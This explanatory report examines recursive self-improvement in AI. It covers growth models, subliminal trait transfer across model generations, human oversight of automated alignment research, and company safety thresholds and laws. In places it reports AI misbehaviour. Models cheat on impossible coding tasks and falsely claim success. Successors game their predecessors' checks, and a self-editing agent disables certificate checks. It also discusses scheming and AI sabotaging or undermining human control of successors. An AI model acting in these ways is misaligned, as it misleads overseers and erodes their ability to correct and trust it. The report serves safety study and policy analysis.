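The calculation is useful mainly because it shows what companies would need to measure. It is too uncertain to settle whether the threshold lies ahead, and Whitfill and Cunningham write in the METR note that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Ord argues that whether growth leads to a singularity depends on its whole future course, so a measurement this year could not confirm or rule out an explosion, though one above the threshold would be evidence for it.

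Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI is likely to help most with the parts of model development that are easy to check, and some of these have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Once such gains run out, progress again depends on the parts AI cannot speed up.

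### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

Lambert agrees that models are improving themselves but describes the process as "lossy", a term usually applied to compression that discards some information. In lossy self-improvement, models become central to building new models, but friction erodes the gains and prevents runaway improvement. Lambert expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

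One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Lambert also remembers the excitement about AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design that never changed the job of a PhD student in the field.

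Each additional agent also tends to help less. Copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions, and someone has to direct them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 tasks a day for them. The last kind of friction is organisational. People decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to let AI run experiments from start to finish with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

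Favaro and Clark answer the point about narrow research in their Anthropic article. They argue that even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, people can spend most of their time on that small part of the work and steer far more research than before, which "still implies compounding acceleration". But a researcher who goes from directing one project to directing ten has made a one-time gain. For the acceleration to compound, the next model would have to let the same person direct many more than ten, which Lambert doubts.

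Some readers of Interconnects questioned whether the friction will last. One asked whether it is structural or will lessen as models get better at dividing research into parts that many agents can do at once. This question seriously challenges the argument about parallel agents, because a model that can plan 300 useful tasks doesn't need a person to think of them. In the essay, Lambert answers only that the models will soon have the same problem.

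Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some easily checked software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people years or even decades. It puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30 per cent, up from about 15. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by then at 60 per cent or more. Much of the disagreement with Lambert is about how much AI research people can turn into tasks that can be checked quickly and reliably. Research taste, which Lambert emphasises, is among the hardest parts to convert.

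A reader also objected to the name. They expected "lossy" to mean that a model improves in one respect while getting worse in others, but most of the essay is about bottlenecks. Lambert replied that an idea needs a term to catch on.

Lambert's prediction of linear progress is hard to test because whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, and Lambert does not name one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly linearly. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is some evidence against steady progress. But Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like "a huge step", so a single jump followed by slower gains would still fit Lambert's essay.

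### Autonomy and acceleration can come apart

A system can work without people and still not accelerate. Karpathy's autoresearch ran unattended for two days, cut training time by about 11 per cent, and was no better at research afterwards. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left the same system running overnight on company data. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 37 experiments and improved a model's performance by 19 per cent. Neither run built a full successor to the agent doing the research, so neither meets Favaro and Clark's definition.

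A company at Cotra's adequacy milestone could meet it. If all its researchers left, tens of thousands of agents might spend five years producing a slightly better model by themselves. The AI would have developed its own successor with no human help, but progress would be far slower than it is now.

For much of the last million years, the human population grew faster than exponentially, without any AI. The economist Michael Kremer, whose work Ord describes, found that its growth rate rose substantially over that period, roughly in proportion to the size of the population. This corresponds to a β of about −1 in the growth equation. More people had more ideas, and better technology could feed more people.

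An AI company could follow a similar pattern. In one of Favaro and Clark's scenarios, people still choose the research directions and judge the results, while each generation of models makes them more productive. If each gain were large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, progress would keep accelerating for a time even though the AI was not autonomous.

Progress could become very fast without meeting either of the stricter tests. Ord, who uses RSI for everything from slight AI assistance to full automation, imagines AI making research ten times as fast and then no faster. People might still be involved, and the curve would keep its old shape, but each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

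## Which classic assumptions apply to each kind

None of the four kinds of recursive self-improvement (RSI) meets all six assumptions of the classic warning about runaway AI. The ratings below describe late 2026.

| Assumption | Output revision | Training on self-generated data | Self-modification | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Fails | Fails | Holds in part | Fails |
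| Direct self-change | Fails | Holds in part | Holds in part | Fails |
| Goals kept through change | Holds | Holds in part | Holds in part | Unknown |
| No need for humans | Holds | Holds in part | Holds in part | Fails |
| Fast cycles | Holds | Holds in part | Holds in part | Fails |
| Gains that outrun growing difficulty | Fails | Fails | Unknown | Unknown |

An explosion depends mainly on the assumption in the last row, so counting how many assumptions each kind meets would be misleading. Output revision meets three, but it leaves the model unchanged, so its gains cannot build into an explosion. Automated AI research fails four, which makes it slower and less direct than the process Yudkowsky imagined, but it could still lead to an explosion.

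### Do models understand themselves?

Lermen argues that today's models, unlike the machine in the classic argument, have no special insight into their own workings. Automated research might therefore consist mostly of what human researchers already do, such as selecting data, tuning settings and building better training tasks. An AI that notices a weakness in itself may not know how to fix it. It has to try a change, train a model and look at the result, which makes the loop slower and less direct than in the classic case. Lermen still expects automation to speed up AI development substantially.

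Some experiments suggest that models know a little about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's activations and then asked it about its internal state, and in some circumstances it answered accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models trained to explain the same computations, an advantage researchers call *privileged access*.

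*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format, while another model first has to learn to translate it. That is a good objection to the idea that models introspect as people do. For self-improvement, the source of the advantage matters less than its extent, which is limited so far. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. In one study it covers, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choice is) than at predicting that of other models.

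Describing an internal state is also much easier than identifying which weights to change. The model in SELFWRITE could examine its own activations, but its edits produced only small gains.

The assumption still holds in part for self-modification, because an agent can read every line of its scaffold. In output revision, the model reads its draft but not its own workings. In training on self-generated data, a training program adjusts the weights, and the model doesn't need to understand anything about them.

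### Improvement by trial and error

One reply to Lermen is that improvement doesn't require understanding. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any, and current systems improve in a similar way, by trying many changes and keeping the few that work. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, and AIDE² kept seven of 99 rewrites.

The reply is right that improvement doesn't require understanding, but guessing takes more experiments. At the rate of Karpathy's agent, one success takes about 35 attempts. If each experiment lasts five minutes, 35 in a row take just under three hours. If each needs a week on a large model, they take eight months. Running them side by side shortens the wait but requires more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, similarly argues that even digital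 researchers that think at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

Trial and error also needs a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that capabilities research usually has one, because developers can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. Alignment research has no such score, because the real test would be whether a model does harm once people rely on it, and nobody can safely run that test on a very capable system. So a lack of self-knowledge is a smaller obstacle to building a more capable successor than to building one with the right goals.

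Lermen thinks automated researchers may eventually discover architectures that are easier to interpret, which would make the classic kind of self-improvement possible after all.

### What "self" means when a model builds a successor

The assumption of direct self-change holds only partly for self-modification. No system has redesigned its own neural network, and the Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of an agent, not the one that is running. Training on self-generated data does change a model's own weights, but in STaR only the data carried over between rounds, not the weights. Automated AI research doesn't meet the assumption because it produces a different model. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that no AI can yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

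The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* contrasts hard RSI, which keeps the AI's memories and goals intact, with easy RSI, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop better AI. When one reader didn't see how creating "a new version of itself" differed from creating a successor, the poster replied that GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy RSI, while GPT-5 turning itself into something else without losing the information in its weights would be hard RSI.

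Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense. For them it means only that the process of improvement refers back to itself, and they say one could equally call it "recursive auto-improvement". They describe three ways it could work:

- *Genetic*: AI produces better code, architectures or chip designs for the next generation.
- *Memetic*: AI produces reusable material, such as proofs, software tools or training text, that saves later systems effort.
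- *Cooperative*: AI agents specialise, and the group reinvests the resources this frees.

No single model has to survive from one round to the next in any of them.

The structural reading is enough for the growth argument, because a company whose models build better models will make faster progress whether or not any one mind persists. It is less helpful for the goals argument, which depends on what passes from one model to the next, because training text might carry goals while a better architecture does not.

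The difference also affects how well people can monitor the process. *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* distinguishes an AI that modifies its own thinking from AIs that do ordinary research on other systems, and lists monitoring opportunities among the most important differences. An agent that builds a successor leaves code, data and test results that people can inspect, and they can examine the new model before using it. A mind that rewrites itself while it runs might leave far less to inspect. The "fails" in the table is therefore an advantage for safety, provided that people do the monitoring.

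### Why a successor may not share its maker's goals

A model that edits only its scaffold keeps its weights and any goals they contain, although new instructions can still change what it does. Output revision doesn't change the model, so it trivially meets the assumption that goals are preserved. A model that builds a successor faces the same alignment problem as human developers. If it doesn't know how its preferences are stored in its weights, it can't copy them into the successor, so it has to choose data and rewards and test whether the new model behaves as intended.

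Lermen adds that each new generation may learn to game training tasks that a less capable generation designed. Suppose a model checks its successor's research reports and rewards those in which it finds no errors. The successor earns the same reward for a correct report as for one whose errors the older model cannot find, so it may learn to write either.

If an AI's goals already conflict with what people want, hard RSI preserves the conflict. According to the forum post, hard RSI involves no danger of misalignment because the AI creates no successor, but that is true only from the AI's own point of view. A reply to the post gives an example from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, in which the AI Agent-4 is already misaligned when it designs Agent-5.

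The poster also sees some hope in easy RSI. If nobody has solved alignment, a superintelligent successor threatens today's AIs as well as people, so these AIs would have a reason to help solve it and to slow the race. This assumes that they care about their own survival and recognise the threat, which is questioned in the same reply. Even if they do, an AI protecting itself might try to align its successor with its own goals rather than people's.

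### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that has nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

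1. An instruction gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 number sequences.
3. A filter removes malformed answers and anything that refers to the trait.
4. A student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student about its preferences and compare it with a student that learned from an ordinary teacher.

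The effect can be very large. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, compared with about 78 per cent for the student of a teacher that favoured him. A simple classifier could barely tell number sequences from the two kinds of teacher apart, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

But a student doesn't reliably copy its teacher. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name some animals, including elephants and dogs, after learning from teachers that favoured them. Training on data from teachers that favoured a particular politician also had an unintended effect: Qwen became less likely to refuse questions about politicians. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own.

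The important question for self-improvement is whether such traits last for many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the process ten times in a row. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, had it continue number sequences, and kept only answers made up of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, and that copy wrote the numbers for the next one. When asked to choose an animal, the model trained to favour owls mentioned them in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned them.

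Vo and colleagues also measured how far the owl training had shifted the models' activations. The tenth generation still had about 58 per cent of the first model's shift. From the first generation on, the decline closely followed a power law,

shift after *k* generations ∝ k^(−0.11).

Each doubling of the number of generations removes only about 7 per cent of the shift. If the curve continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45 per cent.

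The trait could also be present without showing in the model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal shift was still there. When they added that shift to the original model's activations, the model mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers, even without the system prompt. A test of behaviour alone could therefore have missed the trait.

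These results come from one small model and involve a harmless preference, which is much simpler than a goal that guides long plans. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three starting models because those produced plenty of usable data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains only an adapter. Vo and colleagues, who also used LoRA, note that the effect disappeared in that study when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect has also usually required a teacher and student that start from the same weights or behave alike, and a successor with a new architecture might not meet that condition.

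However, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicts the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes another route, which works between different models. Researchers took existing pairs of better and worse answers and selected those that a model would rank more decisively if it had a hidden instruction, for example to flatter users. Other models trained on the selected pairs became more flattering. An AI that chooses training data for its successor might pass on a bias in the same way. The researchers selected the pairs on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

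Defences are improving too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tested and described a method that detects and prevents it without making the student worse at the task.

### Does drift make the danger smaller?

Inherited traits matter more because they don't always fade, though they rarely grew in one set of 270 trials. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery and contempt for humanity, and then trained each generation on the previous one's output. In those 270 trials, in which models trained on documents, a trait's score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 by the fourth round or later only 12 times. A small change could also stop a trait from growing. In another set-up, a superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started it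 with 24 examples but faded almost to nothing with 26. Where traits grew in these trials, the models generally became less coherent, and one ended up answering mostly in emojis.

Traits did grow reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous round's weights and trained the model to prefer its own latest answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model.

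Starting again is more like building a successor, and continuing is more like a system that keeps modifying itself, as the classic machine does. Traits grew most with continuing, which is some evidence against the idea that self-change is safer for an AI's goals. It doesn't refute Lermen's version of that idea, which is about an AI that understands how its preferences are stored. The models in this experiment neither understood the changes nor chose them.

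Drift weakens one part of the classic warning. An AI with a harmful goal might build a successor that lacks it, so the first mistake isn't necessarily permanent. People can also test each new generation before anyone depends on it, when it is easier to reject. But good goals can be lost just as easily. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of keeping acceptable goals, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per generation, it would be about 90 per cent.

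Drift may also only delay the classic problem. If a later generation has harmful goals and is capable enough to protect them, Omohundro's argument applies from then on. People then have to worry about a mistake in any generation instead of one bad goal at the start, and nothing in the evidence shows that this danger is smaller. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes checking for drift during self-improvement so that developers can catch it before it compounds. These checks help only if they can detect traits that a model isn't showing, such as the owl preference when its system prompt is absent.

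### Where people still decide

The assumption that the cycle needs no humans holds for output revision, since nobody has to approve each draft. Self-modification and training on self-generated data can run unattended for days, but people still choose the test tasks and decide when to stop and whether to use the result. In automated AI research, people also set priorities, allocate chips and judge which findings to build on.

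Chen and colleagues divide setting a research direction into two problems, first deciding which ideas deserve evaluation and then checking whether they work. AI can take over the checking as evaluators improve. Better evaluators don't solve the first problem, which suggests that people will remain involved in it longer.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how this role might shrink in alignment research. Under a common plan, Agent *N* helps people make sure that Agent *N* + 1 is safe, and Agent *N* + 1 then helps with Agent *N* + 2. Each round ends with an estimate of how likely the new agent is to be scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden objective. Early on, agents run experiments while people set the targets and weigh the evidence. Later, agents also invent the methods and write the safety assessment, and people act more like research funders who read the final report.

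At that stage, human approval could become a formality that slows the cycle a little but no longer gives an independent judgement of whether the assessment is right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Training on human feedback removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

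Adding more reviewing agents doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three agents check a successor, and each misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss it one time in ten. When that happens, the report still lists three approvals, and a person who simply trusts it adds no protection.

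Current models give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. But impossible tasks are an extreme test, and most such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In it, AI agents retrained other models to correct known faults. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (about 2.4 per cent) for cheating, and none of the confirmed cases were among the reported methods. But people could already measure these faults, and Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about judgements for which no such measure exists.

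Another approach is to predict misalignment before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that does this significantly better than chance, using the training data, the model and the situations in which people will test it. This could be useful where AI runs its own training experiments and no person would catch a bad model afterwards. Editing real training data in response to the system's warnings often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the models also behaved better.

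### How long a round takes

Output revision takes seconds or minutes. Self-modification is slower because the system has to test each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed about four hours per round, and AIDE² about two. The time needed to train on self-generated data varies much more. The agents that corrected known alignment faults used training runs of about 30 minutes on one chip, which let them try hundreds of ideas, but training a leading model takes far longer.

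Automated AI research doesn't meet the assumption of fast cycles because each round has to wait for a new model. Individual experiments can be much quicker, so the rating could change if agents learned to improve large models through small, frequent updates. If people stopped checking the results carefully, the remaining delay would come from computing and physical work such as making chips.

Output revision and training on self-generated data fail the assumption in the last row of the table because their gains have mostly shrunk, while the evidence on the other two kinds is too uncertain to show whether they meet it. Genewein and colleagues think one of the most plausible barriers is the "evaluation problem", in which self-improvement stalls or goes wrong because the methods for judging it do not improve quickly enough.

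### Dangers outside the classic argument

Successors can inherit ordinary mistakes as well as goals, though the classic argument concentrates on goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Hyperagents, the system that edits its own editor. Researchers gave it programming tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning because no outside authority has confirmed them. To get the tasks to work, the editing part added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check.

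Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Presumably the system kept the line because a program that skips the check still works on those clean tasks. No version needed a harmful goal. People could have found this flaw by reading the instructions, but a similar flaw in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

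Another danger is that many companies speed up together. Yudkowsky mainly feared a single project that leaves the rest behind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat competition between developers as a separate route to catastrophe. They express the general problem of control as a gap,

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time *t* and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand and restrain them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate.

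The gap between AI companies and the outsiders who check their work can widen even if no company gains a lead. If five companies all double their pace, their ranking may stay the same while outside testers and regulators have twice as much to examine each year. A company that stops for extra tests may fall behind the other four, so every company has a reason to keep its reviews short.

The companies' mistakes may not stay separate either, because models learn from text that other models wrote. A flaw could spread from one developer to another as well as from one generation to the next. Vo and colleagues tested only single chains of models, and they say it is still unknown whether mixing data from many sources would dilute a hidden trait or reinforce it.

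## How safety policies and laws define the danger

A rule about recursive self-improvement (RSI) needs a criterion that people can check, such as what a model can do, how fast a company's models improve, whether that improvement could continue without people, or whether somebody approved a change. Companies, lawmakers and scientists have chosen different criteria, so a company can be past one threshold and well short of another.

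### What the companies measure

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company plans to take. All three set thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research, but only OpenAI's mentions self-improvement.

The "AI Self-improvement" category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers how far an AI system can speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)".

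OpenAI considers a model Critical if it sees either of two signs. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

OpenAI's wording equates RSI with full automation, but the speed test doesn't require full automation. If people and agents together made OpenAI's models improve five times as fast, the model would count as Critical even if people still made every important decision. Agents that could slowly build a successor on their own would not count as Critical unless they were superhuman researchers.

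The speed test also detects the danger late, because three months of sustained progress at four weeks per generation produces about three new generations, which would have taken about sixty weeks at the 2024 pace.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at comparable cost.

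Google gives no figure for "substantially", and "any team" is ambiguous. Suppose a model could replace the team that filters training data but not the team that designs architectures. It would have reached the automation level if "any" means "at least one", but not if it means "every".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, an AI that did their work for $4 billion would meet Anthropic's threshold but presumably not Google's.

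The other route is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities as a whole advance at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even more acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years bring a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, so progress has doubled if that gain happens in one year.

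That test is hard to meet if AI speeds up only the algorithms, because research on them would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. Computing power would still contribute its usual factor of 3, so algorithms would have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient in one year, which normally takes three.

| Threshold | What it measures | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
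| OpenAI, High | Usefulness to researchers | Strengthen security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research ability, or speed | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, acceleration | Speed | Protect the weights at about level 3 on a scale from the research organisation RAND |
| Google, automation | Ability to replace a team | Protect the weights at about level 4, if the whole field does so |
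| Anthropic, automated research | Ability to replace all research staff, or speed | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment and get outside review |

OpenAI's halt may affect only one model, though it looks like the strictest response. The halt also applies to Critical hacking abilities, which OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out. When OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure computers that August, its researchers moved to other models and total research hardly fell.

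### What these thresholds would miss

The companies' thresholds are mainly about automated AI research. A model that revises its answers or trains on its own data doesn't reach any of them unless the result speeds up research. OpenAI's definition could cover self-modification, but self-modification isn't a criterion for either of its levels. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its scaffold for months and still not reach the High level unless it became useful enough to OpenAI's researchers.

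Measuring effects makes sense, because a self-modifying system that achieves little is not much of a threat. But a company's records cover only its own work, so a small laboratory elsewhere could make a breakthrough without affecting these measurements. The speed of research is also no guide to a model's goals, since a successor could inherit a hidden trait from the model that made it while research continued at its usual pace.

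Anthropic addresses this partly through a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. A model could do this without accelerating AI development. Google similarly has a lower level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

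### The dispute over a factor of two

In 2026, people publicly disputed whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August covering the period up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

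The private version of the report was less definite. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the speedup as about 2 rather than below 2.

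METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are compatible because a model can speed up research considerably and still lack the ability or tendency to cause a catastrophe. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

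Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was also about 2, with values near 1.3 or 3 possible. Anthropic's policy allows for some of this uncertainty. To cross the threshold, the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so it could cross before the doubling shows up in its data.

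Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but reports that the company says only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold in the filing for its stock market listing.

The wording of Anthropic's policy leaves some doubt about Cotra's conclusion. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as two baselines, one of which is the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. METR instead compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included slow stretches.

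The other baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect now if AI were not contributing significantly. If METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration, a pace that has doubled would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so it is only about 1.7 times this baseline (2 / 1.2). To double the baseline, progress would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate. That is within the range METR considers possible, so the calculation doesn't show that Anthropic is below the threshold either.

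A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Anthropic's strongest promise also depends on this label. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development for as long as it takes to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors would be hard to meet with rivals close behind.

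Anthropic used to have an earlier warning level. According to its list of policy changes, in March 2025 it split its research threshold into the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. The 2026 policy has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier ones. If the policy had one, people would now be arguing about a system like OpenAI's "automated research intern" while the consequences were still mild.

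### The Beijing red line

Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 and issued a joint statement, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety series, that lists several red lines for AI. One rules out any AI that can "copy or improve itself" unless people have explicitly approved it. The approval requirement also applies to creating new systems with similar or greater abilities.

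The literal wording also covers routine training. A model that trains on its own correct solutions to 1,000 math problems has helped to improve itself, and nobody approved the individual solutions or updates. A coding assistant that saves a new line in its instructions file without asking does the same on a smaller scale. Copying is also routine, because companies run many copies of a model at once and software starts more when demand rises.

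Whether the red line restricts anything depends on how much one approval can cover. If developers approve all of this when they start the training run or switch on the assistant's memory, routine training is acceptable. But the same reading could also permit what the scientists wanted to prevent, because a company might approve a single project called "build the next model" and leave its agents alone for a year.

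A workable version could require new approval at specific points, such as before a changed system gets more computing power or starts work on its successor. Auditors can more easily check whether someone gave approval than estimate the pace of progress. But approval means little if the person approving only skims a report that agents wrote, which is the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Output revision would not cross the red line, even read literally, because it leaves the system unchanged. Of these rules, only the red line plainly covers training on self-generated data and self-modification, however small their effects.

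### What the laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also agree to draw up a framework.

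These duties give the companies' wording more weight, since regulators and the public can compare what a company does with what it wrote. But a company that writes its own thresholds can choose convenient ones. Its legal documents may also define terms differently from its main policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while separate compliance frameworks cover the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53.

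### Proposals to control the pace

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the number of signatories at more than 1,350. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development, whatever speed they eventually choose.

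OpenAI's blueprint proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, the main institution for evaluating the most advanced models and "measuring recursive self-improvement". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US nonprofit, commented that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. One prerequisite is surely agreement on what the center would measure, since OpenAI's own definition combines full automation with a fivefold speedup.

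The institute has started a project on this question. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

The question about configurations is useful because the same model can have very different roles. In one company, it might suggest a change to the training code and wait for an engineer to decide. In another, it might start training runs, grade the results and use the best one. If both companies improved their models equally fast, a speed threshold would treat them alike, even though people in the first company have far more chances to catch a mistake.

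In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for several risks, including automated R&D, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety.

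The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), comes closest to a rule about RSI itself. It outlines a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause and considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

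A waiting period of fixed length slows progress proportionally more as research speeds up. Suppose each much stronger model takes 120 days to build and immediately starts work on the next. Making each model wait 60 days before starting would lengthen the cycle by half, to 180 days. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would triple the cycle, to 90 days. In practice the delay would be smaller, because older models could keep working in the meantime.

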